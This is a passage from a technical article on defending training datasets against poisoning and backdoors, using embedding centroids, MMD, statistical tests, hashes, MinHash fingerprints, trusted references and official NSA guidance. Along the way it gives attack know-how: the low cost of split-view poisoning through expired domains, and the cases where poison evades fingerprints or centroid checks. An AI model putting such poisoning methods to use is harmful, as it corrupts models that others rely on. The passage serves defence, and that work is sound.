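A fixed encoder may barely represent a trigger, but training a classifier on the poisoned data strongly favors representing it, because the trigger predicts the label. A defender can therefore train a model on the suspect dataset and use the model's internal features as embeddings.

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 after adding images with a trigger and a false label. The poisoned images stood out in the classifier's later layers, but when the same method was applied to the raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

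In one experiment, Tran and colleagues labelled images of planes containing a trigger as birds. The poison moved the mean of the bird class by 6.2, a small shift compared with the mean's length of 79. The largest singular value, which measures spread in the most variable direction, rose by 35%, from 1,194 to 1,613. Tran and colleagues based their method on that direction, which a defender can find without a trusted reference.

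However, a shift of 6.2 is large compared with chance variation. A singular value of 1,194 for 5,000 clean birds implies a standard deviation of about 17 in the most variable direction, so the average of 5,000 birds would typically vary by only about 0.24 along it. With clean birds for comparison, a defender could probably have detected this attack from the centroid too. But the poisoned and clean images in this experiment were all in the training data, and a trusted reference that the classifier had never seen might have a different centroid for that reason alone. Adding the reference images to the training data would reduce this problem.

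Training on the suspect data doesn't always make poison stand out. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied Tran and colleagues' method to a clean-label backdoor with 100 poisoned images among 800 in the target class. The experimenters specified which class to examine and set the method to flag 135 images. For most of the class pairs tested, it still flagged no poisoned images, because they lay too close to the clean ones.

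Rescaling the features can expose poison that would be invisible in the directions of greatest spread. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a method that estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data in a way that resists outliers, then rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction. The Mahalanobis distance between centroids uses the same rescaling.

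The main disadvantage of using the suspect data is that the defender has to train a model on it first. This takes little compute for a small image dataset, but for the training data of a large language model, a fixed encoder may be the only practical option.

### Tests that look beyond the average

Once the defender has chosen an encoder, the next choice is how to compare the two sets of embeddings. The Fréchet distance is the most direct extension of the centroid comparison. If the datasets have means *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ and covariance matrices *S*₁ and *S*₂, then

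squared Fréchet distance = |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|² + tr(*S*₁ + *S*₂ − 2(*S*₁*S*₂)^½).

The second part is zero when the covariances are equal. It grows if the embeddings become more or less spread out, or if two coordinates start to vary together. Estimating the covariances takes a lot of data, for the same reason as with the Mahalanobis distance.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two datasets one coordinate at a time. For every value, it finds the share of items in each dataset at or below that value, and the test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. The test responds to any change in a coordinate's distribution. With 768 coordinates, the defender runs 768 tests and needs a multiple-testing correction such as Bonferroni's.

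The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole distributions. It uses a kernel, a function *k* that measures how similar two embeddings are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−|*x* − *y*|²/*s*), which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number *s* is the bandwidth, which controls how quickly the similarity falls. If *x* and *x*′ are independent draws from one distribution and *y* and *y*′ are independent draws from the other, then

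MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

If the distributions are the same, items are as similar to those in the other dataset as to those in their own, and the result is zero.

Suppose a reference has equal numbers of items at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a new dataset has equal numbers of items at only (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both centroids are (0, 0), so comparing the centroids does not reveal the difference.

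With *s* = 4, the kernel gives 1 for two items at the same corner, 0.368 for neighbouring corners and 0.135 for opposite corners. The average similarity between two random items from the reference is (1 + 0.368 + 0.368 + 0.135)/4 = 0.468. For two from the new dataset it is (1 + 0.135)/2 = 0.568, because they are more often at the same corner. For one item from each it is 0.468. MMD² is therefore 0.468 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.468 = 0.100.

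The next table adds three other changes to the same reference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov column gives the larger of the values for the two coordinates.

| New dataset | Gap between centroids | Squared Fréchet distance | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item moves right by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.101 |
| The square doubles in size | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.336 |
| Only two opposite corners remain | 0 | 1.17 | 0 | 0.100 |
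| The square turns by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.008 |

The columns use different scales, so only the zeros are directly comparable. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test misses the dataset with two corners because each coordinate, taken separately, is still 1 half the time and −1 the other half. The Fréchet distance misses the rotated square because its mean and covariance haven't changed. MMD responds to all four changes, but its value for the rotated square is so small that detecting the rotation would take much more data.

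*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) studied a counterpart to the two-corner case, in which attacks on image generators change which features occur together. To judge whether a victim would notice, it compared how often each feature appeared on its own and the means of continuous features, and measured a Fréchet distance between images. It left out joint frequencies on the grounds that a victim could not realistically compute them for every combination of features. That is reasonable for a complete list of combinations, but a defender could still check a few important pairs or run MMD on the embeddings.

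### Two meanings of "mean embedding"

Papers on MMD often describe it as the distance between two mean embeddings, as *USAD* (2026) does for detecting manipulated inputs. Here, a mean embedding is the average after the kernel has mapped each of the encoder's vectors into another space, whereas a centroid averages those vectors directly. For the Gaussian kernel, that space has infinitely many dimensions, but the distance can be computed from similarities between pairs of items, without computing the averages themselves.

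With the Gaussian kernel, two different distributions always have different kernel mean embeddings, whereas many different distributions share a centroid. If the kernel is the ordinary dot product, the kernel mean embedding is the centroid. MMD is then exactly the Euclidean distance between the centroids, so comparing centroids is the simplest case of MMD.

MMD also has difficulty with low poison rates. If an attacker replaces a random fraction *e* of the items, the kernel mean embedding moves by *e* times the distance between the kernel mean embeddings of the poison and the clean data. Halving the poison rate therefore cuts MMD² to a quarter, as it does the squared distance between centroids. MMD can detect kinds of poison that an average cannot, but there must still be enough poisoned items to stand out from the noise.

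### Computing cost and a shortcut

MMD uses the similarity of every pair of items. Two datasets of 100,000 items each form about 20 billion pairs. With 768 numbers per embedding, that takes roughly 15 trillion multiplications, compared with about 150 million additions for the two centroids. Storing all the similarities for a permutation test would take about 80 gigabytes. A large machine can handle this, but datasets ten times bigger would need a hundred times as much computation and storage.

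For this reason, *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) limited the reference to 1,000 items for MMD. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test scales better because it only has to sort each coordinate, but one check of ten new items against a million reference items still took 95 seconds. Most of that time probably went into sorting the reference, which a defender could sort once and save.

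Random Fourier features make MMD much faster to compute. They replace the infinitely many dimensions of the Gaussian kernel with a few hundred random ones. Each new coordinate is the cosine of a random weighted sum of the embedding's numbers plus a random offset. The defender computes, say, 500 such coordinates for every item, averages them within each dataset, and takes the squared Euclidean distance between the averages. This is a centroid comparison on the new coordinates, and its result approximates MMD². In the example of 100,000 items per dataset, it takes about 77 billion multiplications, about 200 times fewer than the exact method, and the defender can store the reference average as 500 numbers.

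*Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Yang, 2026) compared the shortcut with exact MMD on simulated 768-dimensional embeddings, with 500 items in each group. The two methods agreed in all three cases tested (no change, a mild shift and a severe shift). The target false alarm rate was 5%, and the actual rate ranged from 5% to 8.5% depending on the bandwidth. The simulated shifts moved the mean, so a centroid comparison might have detected them too.

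The bandwidth matters more than the number of random features. A common rule bases it on the median distance between items. At that setting, Yang's test always detected both shifts, but at a quarter of it, the detection rate fell to 6.5% for the mild shift and 51.5% for the severe one. If the bandwidth is too small, almost every pair of items has a similarity near zero, which leaves the test little information for telling the two sets apart. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) reduces this risk by averaging kernels with bandwidths of half, one, two and four times the median setting. Its detector compares batches of queries to a language model with ordinary traffic to find users trying to copy the model. It sets the threshold by comparing batches of ordinary queries with each other, and a defender checking training data could do the same with batches of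 trusted data.

### A classifier as a test

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. The defender splits each dataset in half, trains on one half of each, and measures accuracy on the rest. If the datasets come from the same source and are the same size, the classifier should be right about half the time. The defender then uses a binomial test to check whether the accuracy is too high to be due to chance.

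The classifier can work directly on images or text instead of fixed embeddings, so it can learn to use a detail that a general-purpose encoder would have discarded. But it has to find that detail in the training half of the data. It will also learn any harmless difference, such as a new image format, that separates the datasets more easily than the poison does.

### What "Failing Loudly" measured

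Rabanser and colleagues compared these choices systematically on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They left the reference images unchanged and altered the test images in ten ways, including random noise, rotations, small changes designed to fool a classifier, and removing images from one class. They varied the strength of the alterations, altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, and drew between 10 and 10,000 images for each test. They counted a test as successful if it detected the change at the 5% significance level, and repeated each case on five random splits of the data.

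They also varied the representation. The options included raw pixels, two linear compressions of the pixels, autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it), and the probabilities that a classifier trained on clean data assigned to the ten classes. For each representation with several coordinates, they tried both MMD and a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each coordinate with a Bonferroni correction. They did not test the distance between centroids.

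Testing each class probability separately worked best overall. MMD, which was run on at most 1,000 images because of the computation it requires, worked best with embeddings from an untrained autoencoder. The table shows how often each combination of embedding and test detected a change.

| Share of images altered | Separate tests, 1,000 images | Separate tests, 10,000 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
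|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 66% | 44% |
| 50% | 72% | 85% | 60% |
| 100% | 84% | 86% | 78% |

When every image was altered, ten times as much data raised the detection rate by only two percentage points. The remaining failures were probably alterations that hardly affected the class probabilities. With 10,000 images, the separate tests detected the strongest noise every time and the weakest only 10% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues suggested that when only 10% of the images are altered, looking for individual outliers might work better than comparing distributions. Most poisoning involves an even smaller share of the dataset, far less than 10%.

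The classifier trained to tell the datasets apart needed more data than the other methods. It detected 21% of all the alterations with 100 images, 51% with 1,000 and 67% with 10,000. The separate tests on class probabilities detected 47%, 70% and 79% with the same numbers of images.

The success of class probabilities is a little misleading when looking for a backdoor. They reveal changes, such as heavy noise, that affect a classifier trained on clean data. A small sticker that this classifier ignores would barely change these probabilities, even though it could control a classifier trained on the poisoned images.

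Later studies confirm that the best representation depends on the test and on the amount of data. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used 49,000 images from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, as the reference. They measured how often a test gave a batch of altered images a more suspicious score than an unaltered batch. Guessing would give 50%. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with one standard network, class probabilities achieved almost 100% on batches of 1,000 images, compared with 86% for embeddings. On batches of ten, embeddings achieved 72% and class probabilities 61%.

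More recent work mostly uses MMD as a baseline for detecting drift. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) used it to decide when malware had changed enough to justify retraining a classifier. MMD avoided a lot of retraining with little loss of accuracy, but a method based on counting outliers generally did better. They also note that two-sample tests can give different results for different representations of the same data. Their experiments measured the accuracy of the retrained classifiers, so the outlier method's advantage might not extend to detecting poisoned data.

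### Separating two known sets

The results of *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, the June 2026 study that used the ImageBind encoder, seem much more encouraging at first. The study used 13,000 normal images from ten ImageNet classes and a poisoned version of each, made with small changes designed to fool a trained classifier. These changes reduced the classifier's accuracy from nearly 100% to about 8%. In two-dimensional plots of the ImageBind embeddings, the normal and poisoned images formed clearly separate groups.

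The study reports a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 3.12 for this comparison and 0.71 for a smaller set of images. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The t-SNE program that drew the plots uses it here to measure how much the two-dimensional picture distorts the arrangement of the original embeddings. The figures don't measure how much the poisoned images differ from normal ones.

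The study's better evidence comes from simple classifiers trained on the embeddings. A support vector machine trained on 10% of a set of 500 normal and 500 poisoned images classified all the others correctly. It also performed well on two collections of faces. ImageBind's embeddings therefore contain enough information to recognise this kind of alteration, even in unfamiliar images.

But the classifiers learned from labelled examples of the poison, which a defender with only a clean reference doesn't have. They also did worse on images altered by a different method, which searches for the smallest change that will fool a classifier. And half the images in the main tests were poisoned, which makes any difference between the sets much easier to find than it would be at a realistic poison rate.

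Suppose a classifier flags 99% of poisoned images and 1% of clean ones. In a dataset of 100,000 images with 300 poisoned, it would flag about 297 poisoned images and 997 clean ones, so 77% of its alarms would be false. The total number of alarms could still be useful for checking the dataset as a whole. A clean dataset of the same size would produce about 1,000 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 31, so an excess of 294 is about nine standard deviations. But if the new images were more heavily compressed and the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.3%, the total would rise by about the same amount without any poison.

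## Who supplies the trusted reference

Every comparison described so far needs data or statistics that the defender already trusts. A developer who gets training data from strangers may have neither and must rely on a third party, such as the dataset's publisher, an auditing company or a testing laboratory. The third party can supply hashes of the files, a fingerprint of the whole dataset, or statistics of its embeddings. It can also keep a sample of clean items and compare other people's data with it.

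| What the third party supplies | What it detects | What it ignores | What must come with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hashes | Any change to a file | How much the content changed, and whether the original was clean | The hash function and exactly which bytes it covers |
| Similarity fingerprint | How many identical items two datasets share | What the differing items contain, repeated copies, very small replacements | The fingerprinting method, its settings and the file format |
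| Embedding statistics | A shift in the average content, or in its spread | Changes that cancel out or that the encoder discards | Encoder version, preprocessing, number of items, covariance |
| Clean sample held by an independent body | Any difference that the body's tests can find | Poison too rare to stand out from sampling noise | How the body chose and checked the items, how many there are, and their date |

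The reference needs a digital signature, whoever supplies it. Without one, an attacker who can change the files on a server can probably change the reference stored next to them. A signature proves who issued the reference and that nobody has altered it since, but the issuer may still have been wrong about the data.

### Hashes and split-view poisoning

Publishers of large image datasets often release only web addresses and captions, because hosting the images would be expensive and could raise copyright or privacy problems. In split-view poisoning, someone changes the image at an address after the publisher has compiled the list, so a developer who downloads the dataset months or years later gets a different image from the one the publisher saw, with the same caption.

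*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how little it would have cost to take control of images in web-scale datasets. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying for them, and the next buyer controls every address on the domain. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of the 400 million captioned images it lists. On the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains for sale for less than $1,000, because compiling the list had taken nearly a year.

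To see whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought a few of the domains and recorded the requests, without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 poisoned images, and it misclassified the targeted image as intended in 60% of attempts. Comparing centroids would not reveal so few poisoned images. If they were 0.8 from the images they replaced, as in the earlier example, they would move the average by about a thirtieth of the gap that chance produces between the averages of two independent samples of 400 million.

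Hashes stop this attack if the publisher computes them before the attacker changes the images. The publisher computes a SHA-256 hash of each image while compiling the list and publishes it with the image's address. The developer hashes each downloaded file and discards the file if the two hashes differ. Nobody knows how to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so the check catches even a tiny change to a single image.

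Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, who then added SHA-256 hashes to six of the lists, including LAION-400M. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the download program behind about three quarters of the requests they had recorded. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

A hash is also useless if it covers the wrong data or nobody checks it. The publishers of LAION-5B, a larger list, released hashes of the text of each address and caption, and these hashes stay the same when the image changes. Two older face collections, PubFig and FaceScrub, did have hashes of the images. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each collection and found only one that verified the hashes.

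The main drawback of hashes is that any change to a file alters them, whether a website recompresses, crops or resizes a photograph or an attacker replaces it. Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a list of 3.3 million images, and downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who discarded the rest would lose 62% of the available images, including most of those from sites that routinely recompress their files but few from sites that leave them unchanged.

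Perceptual hashes avoid many of these false alarms because images that look alike have similar hashes. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. However, these hashes offer much weaker protection against deliberate changes, because an attacker can design an image to have the same perceptual hash as the original.

Evidence from outside the images can also reduce false alarms. Carlini and colleagues searched Conceptual Captions for domains whose images and owners had both changed since the list came out. Judging image changes by visual similarity, they found one, bought by a speculator who returned an advertisement for every image request. Using exact hashes added two more, but their original owners still held them and had only let the registration lapse briefly and re-encoded the images. Checking ownership left three domains to investigate, few enough to do by hand, instead of 1.8 million changed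 images.

### Fingerprints that measure overlap

A list of hashes gets long for a big dataset, and comparing two lists requires access to both. In 2025, the security company Trail of Bits released *Datasig*, a prototype that condenses a dataset into 400 hash values. Two organisations can compare these values to estimate how many items their datasets share, without showing each other the data.

Datasig uses MinHash, a method that search engines first used to find duplicate web pages. The program hashes every item in a dataset, in effect shuffles the hashes into 400 different random orders, and keeps only the first hash from each order. These hashes form the dataset's fingerprint. If two datasets are pooled and shuffled, any distinct item is equally likely to come first. Their fingerprints match in that position if the item is in both datasets and differ if it is in only one. The share of matching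 positions therefore estimates the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct items the two datasets share divided by the number in at least one of them.

Suppose someone replaces 1% of a dataset of 100,000 items. The old and new versions share 99,000 items and contain 101,000 distinct items between them, so their Jaccard index is 99,000/101,000, or 0.980. On average, about 392 of the 400 positions will match and eight will differ. The standard deviation is 2.8, so the defender would usually see between 3 and 13 differences and estimate that someone had replaced between 0.4% and 1.7% of the items.

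A fingerprint of 400 hashes can reveal a 1% replacement, even though Trail of Bits gives an error margin of about 5% for that many hashes. The estimate is much more precise when two datasets are nearly identical, and its standard deviation here is only 0.7 percentage points. Identical datasets always have identical fingerprints, so a single mismatch proves that the items have changed.

| Share of items replaced | Jaccard index | Average mismatches out of 400 | Chance of at least one mismatch |
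|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 0.3% | 0.994 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 1% | 0.980 | 7.9 | More than 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.818 | 73 | Almost 100% |

If an attacker replaced the share of the dataset that $60 would have bought, the fingerprint would miss the change 92% of the time. A longer fingerprint would help, but a single hash of the complete dataset detects any change and takes less work. The package computes an identifier for the dataset as well as the similarity fingerprint. Trail of Bits' *Dataset fingerprinting*, the page for the February 2026 version, describes the package as still a proof of concept.

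Trail of Bits used MinHash to estimate the overlap between sets of MNIST digits. For the full training set and half of it, the estimate was 52.5% and the true value 50%. For the test set and a merged collection that contained it, the estimate was 13% and the true value 14.3%. These tests show that MinHash estimates overlap well, but they didn't involve poisoning, and the fingerprint can't distinguish a poisoned replacement from a harmless one.

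A MinHash fingerprint and a centroid can give opposite results. If a publisher recompresses every image, the old and new versions share no identical files, so the estimated overlap falls to zero, while the centroid may hardly move. If an attacker adds a thousand copies of an item already in the dataset, the centroid moves towards that item, but the fingerprint stays the same because it doesn't depend on how often each item occurs.

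### Published embedding statistics

A publisher who cannot release the data could release the centroid of its embeddings, which is only a few hundred numbers. Recipients would embed their own copy or sample and measure the distance between its centroid and the published one. They need to know the exact version of the encoder and every preprocessing step. The publisher could also include a few harmless items with their embeddings, so that recipients can check that their software reproduces them before blaming a difference on tampering.

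The publisher should say how many items it averaged, because the expected gap depends on that number. Suppose a defender with 100,000 items finds that their centroid is 0.02 from the published one, and the variances of the coordinates add up to 0.7, as in the earlier example. If the publisher averaged 1,000 items, chance would typically produce a gap of 0.027, so 0.02 would be unremarkable. If it averaged 100,000, chance would typically produce a gap of only 0.0037, and 0.02 would be overwhelming evidence of a change. If the data consists of groups of similar items, such as pages from the same websites, the publisher should give the number of groups too.

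The covariance matrix lets the defender calculate how much the gap should vary and set a threshold without having the reference items. It also lets the defender compute the Mahalanobis distance. For an embedding of 768 numbers, the matrix takes just over a megabyte. For labelled data, the publisher should give the count, centroid and covariance for each class.

Releasing only summary statistics limits which tests the defender can run. A permutation test needs the individual embeddings. MMD does too, unless the publisher also releases averages of random Fourier features and the random numbers used to generate those features. If a better encoder appears, only someone who still has the original items can compute new statistics.

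Individual embeddings are more useful than averages, as LAION-400M illustrates. Carlini and colleagues could not compare hashes because nobody had saved the original image files, so they compared the original CLIP embeddings with embeddings of the images they downloaded in April 2022, five months after the release. The cosine similarity was below 0.99 for 175 million images. They inspected a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. Many still had their original owners, were for sale, or had removed the content, and none appeared malicious.

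A published centroid would have been nearly useless for finding split-view poisoning in this dataset. If 0.01% of the images were poisoned and their embeddings were 0.8 away from the originals, they would move the centroid by 0.00008. The 175 million changed embeddings each moved by at least 0.14, the distance that corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.99. If a little over a thousandth of this movement were in a shared direction, the harmless changes would move the centroid as far as the poison. That much shared movement seems very likely, because many dead links return similar-looking placeholders.

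### An independent body with a clean sample

Lodge and colleagues' system for detecting counterfeit chips relies on an independent server that holds a clean reference set. They assumed that a trusted organisation, similar to the bodies that already authenticate chips, would run this server separately from the contributors and the server that trains the shared model. Certified laboratories already have collections of authentic components that they could use for the reference set.

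The independent server supplies the encoder, a vision transformer, and the contributors return their embeddings with the labels. For each class, the server has already computed the mean and covariance of the trusted embeddings, and the Mahalanobis distance from the mean within which nearly all of them lie, for example 99%. Embeddings beyond that distance count towards a contributor's outlier fraction, *F*. To look for compact clusters of unusual items, the server pools the contributor's embeddings with the trusted ones and splits each class in two. It then combines *F* with the average shift of the class centroids, *M*, and the cluster score, *C*:

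suspicion = *w*_F × *F*^*p* + *w*_M × *M* + *w*_C × *C*.

The operator chooses the three weights and the exponent *p*. Lodge and colleagues gave the outlier fraction the largest weight because it separated poisoned contributors from honest ones most consistently.

In the main experiment, every image from the five compromised contributors had scratches, and these contributors' outlier fractions were close to 1. An honest contributor whose data matched the reference would have an outlier fraction of about 0.01. Given this difference, the outlier fraction alone could probably have identified all five. The system flagged no honest contributor, and it still separated the two groups when only 90% or 70% of each compromised contributor's images had scratches.

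It is unsurprising that one compromised contributor overlapped with the honest ones at 50%, because leaving half the images clean roughly halves both the outlier fraction and the mean shift. If *p* were 2, the outlier term would fall to about a quarter. The mean shift is also noisy for contributors this small. The training set had about 4,470 images, so contributors averaged 89 each, with about 45 in each of the two classes. If their embeddings varied as much as those in the earlier example, chance alone would typically move a class centroid by about 0.12. The system's success is therefore mainly evidence for counting outliers with a trusted reference.

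Checking accuracy would have been a poor substitute, because poisoning reduced it only from 94.47% to 93.01% when the contributors' models were combined in the standard way. Removing the five contributors brought it back to 94.17%.

The experiment was easier than a real deployment in several ways. The contributors' images came from one dataset that Lodge and colleagues divided at random, so honest contributors differed less than companies with different cameras and chips would. The researchers expect greater variety to narrow the margin between honest and poisoned contributors. They tested neither label changes nor attackers who adapt to the check, even though every contributor receives the encoder. The server also relies on contributors to compute their own embeddings and cannot verify that these come from the images a contributor later trains on. An independent body that receives the images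 can avoid this problem, but contributors then lose the privacy the system was meant to preserve.

### When the reference contains poison too

If a fraction *e* of the new data is poisoned and a fraction *r* of the reference contains the same kind of poison, the expected gap between the centroids is

gap = (*e* − *r*) × (mean of the poison − mean of the clean data).

A reference drawn at random from a compromised source has, on average, the same poison rate as the source. The poison's effects on the two sets of embeddings then cancel in the comparison, and collecting more data doesn't help. This is the most serious way for a reference to fail because the result looks the same as it would for clean data. It can easily happen when a developer picks some items from a new dataset, looks through them briefly and treats them as trusted.

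The formula also implies that a small amount of poison in the reference only slightly distorts a centroid comparison. One poisoned item among 100 trusted ones would make a poison rate of 10% look like 9%. Some other defences are far more fragile. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five methods that need clean data, none of them a centroid comparison. One detector found 99.95% of poisoned images when it had 100 clean examples, but only 3.11% when one of those examples was replaced with a poisoned image. A method for removing backdoors normally reduced the attack's success rate to 12.58%, but the rate was 81.82% with eight poisoned images among 1,000 trusted ones.

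Random samples are rarely pure enough for such methods. If 0.3% of the data is poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 items has only a 5% chance of containing no poisoned items, so somebody has to check them.

People are much better at spotting poisoned images when the labels are false than when they are correct. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and gave each one 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, of which 10% were poisoned. The experts caught about 92% of the images with only a false label, and 89% of those with both a false label and an altered picture. When the picture was altered but the label was correct, as in a clean-label attack, they missed more than 86%. They also rejected 9% of the clean images. The study used only one dataset of low-resolution images, and people might do better with larger images.

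By these figures, such inspection would improve a reference only a little. Suppose 1,000 images include 100 with altered pictures and correct labels. The experts would keep about 86 of these and about 818 of the 900 clean images. The "trusted" set would still be 9.5% poisoned, so if the rest of the data were 10% poisoned, comparing the two would show a difference of only 0.5 percentage points. With a reference of about 1,000 items, the earlier test could detect rates no lower than about 2.2%, so it would miss the poisoning.

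Some methods try to extract a clean set automatically, for example by selecting the items nearest the average of their class. Zeng and colleagues tried this with 100 images per class, using averages of the raw pixels. For two clean-label attacks, 90% of the selected images in the target class were clean, the same share a random selection would give. For a BadNets attack, 63% were clean, slightly below the 67% expected from a random selection. The method helped only against targeted label changes, where it raised the clean share from 83% to 92%. Averages of embeddings might do better, but an attacker's items don't have to be unusual, so the items nearest the average may still be poisoned.

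Zeng and colleagues' method looks for a split of the dataset in which a model trained on one part makes large errors on the other. Poison usually follows different patterns from clean data, so a good split leaves most of the poison in the part with large errors. The method weights every item, adjusts the weights during training, and keeps the items with the highest weights. In tests on four datasets, it selected sets without any poisoned items under a wide range of attacks.

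*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) starts with a few items from each class that meet a very strict standard, then adds more to form a larger clean set. It assumes that poisoned items are a minority in each class. Zeng and colleagues likewise assumed that most of the data was clean. This assumption is reasonable for most backdoor attacks, but it could fail if an attacker has poisoned most of a small class.

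A set selected this way can help train a clean model without being a good reference for a centroid comparison. The selected items are not a random sample, because the method tends to select items that are easy for a model to learn. Their average would probably differ from that of the full dataset even if nobody had poisoned the data, and in a permutation test this difference would count as evidence of a change.

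### Small and unrepresentative references

A clean reference can still be too small or unrepresentative. A small sample mostly leads to missed poison, as the earlier example showed, while an unrepresentative one mostly leads to false alarms.

Suppose outdoor scenes make up 30% of the photographs in the reference and 32% of those in the source, and the average outdoor photograph is 0.5 from the average indoor one. The centroids then differ by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Poisoned items 0.8 from the clean centroid would have to make up 1.25% of the data to cause an equally large gap. With 100,000 items in each dataset, the threshold in the earlier example was 0.0045, so the test would flag nearly every clean dataset. Adding more items of the same kind would make false alarms even more likely, because it would lower the threshold without reducing the gap.

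The defender could raise the threshold above 0.01, but would then miss smaller amounts of poison. It is usually better to correct the imbalance by comparing outdoor photographs with outdoor ones and indoor with indoor. The defender must know what the reference lacks to do this, so a laboratory that supplies a clean sample should describe how it chose the items, including their sources, dates and the proportions of different kinds. Lodge and colleagues warn that a reference that is too small or too uniform would make honest contributors look more varied, and they plan to study how thresholds should change with the reference's size and make-up.

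A reference becomes unrepresentative with age because ordinary changes in the data accumulate after collection. A supplier may want to keep the reference items secret, since attackers who know them can design poison that resembles them. But secrecy makes it harder for others to check that the reference is sound.

### Using several references

If one supplier provides every reference, a single mistake or compromised server can invalidate every check. References from several suppliers reduce this risk if the suppliers collected and checked their data separately. Two samples from the same web crawl may contain the same poison, even if different companies publish them.

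Several small references can also replace a larger one. In the example with 100,000 new items, averaging the centroids of three references of 1,000 items each would lower the smallest detectable poison rate from 2.2% to about 1.3%. But if one of the references is bad, the average shifts by a third of that reference's error.

Taking the median of the three centroids, one coordinate at a time, limits this damage. In each coordinate, the median lies between the values from the two good references, however extreme the bad one is. The result is a little noisier when all three references are good. The defender also has to estimate a new threshold for the median.

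Comparing the references with each other also helps. If a new dataset is far from one reference but close to two others that are also close to each other, the odd reference deserves investigation before the new dataset does. If all three references agree and the dataset is far from them all, contamination of a single reference no longer plausibly explains the distance, but a benign change in the data still could.

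The supplier might also give different customers different references, either deliberately or because someone has broken into its server. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs, like those browsers use to check website certificates. If a publisher had to record every version of its addresses, captions and hashes in such a log, customers could confirm that they had all received the same one. This would make a targeted substitution much easier to discover, though it would not show that the version was clean.

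### What official guidance asks of suppliers

The NSA guidance of May 2025, which is advice rather than regulation, includes specific requests to people who supply training data. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

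Under the guidance, curators who publish lists of links should attach a cryptographic hash to every raw item. They should also download the data again periodically, check anything that has changed, and remove or flag altered items. This would help with the false alarms on recompressed images, because a curator who confirmed that a change was harmless could publish a new hash. Otherwise, developers who follow the guidance and discard every file that fails the check could lose a large part of an older dataset, as the Conceptual Captions figures show.

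The NSA guidance also recommends signing the original dataset and having each person who later revises it sign their revision. If someone permanently resizes or crops an item, the new version should go into the database as a separate entry with a record of the change. A defender comparing embeddings could use these records to prepare the reference in the same way. The developer should check the database's certificate before each training run and stop if it is invalid.

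An attacker can time malicious edits to a site such as Wikipedia so that they appear in a snapshot. To counter this, the guidance suggests copying pages in random order or holding the copy until editors have reviewed recent changes. Carlini and colleagues estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would increase the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. A snapshot prepared this way would be a better reference for later versions, though it could still contain subtle malicious edits that nobody recognised.

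Web crawls have no original version to hash, so the NSA guidance suggests relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting an image and caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule would also discard most material that appears only once. The guidance advises organisations that cannot check crawled data properly to avoid using it until better ways of establishing trust exist. Developers of large language models are unlikely to follow that advice because so much of their data comes from crawls.

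Under the guidance, curators should certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it, and buyers should consider requiring a formal certificate that it is free from known compromised data. A supplier could honestly sign such a certificate for a dataset containing undetected poison. The guidance recommends statistical checks for anomalies before training but does not recommend that curators publish embedding statistics, so a developer who wants to compare centroids will usually have to obtain a clean sample and compute them independently.

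## From an alarm to the poisoned items

A centroid comparison can show that a dataset has changed, but not which items are responsible. To find them, the defender has to score every item separately, and can use the same clean sample to do it.

### Distance from a class centroid

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, define two scores for datasets with two classes. Let *a* be the centroid of the class that an item's label names, and *b* the centroid of the other class. Then

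sphere score = |*x* − *a*|

slab score = |(*x* − *a*) · (*a* − *b*)|.

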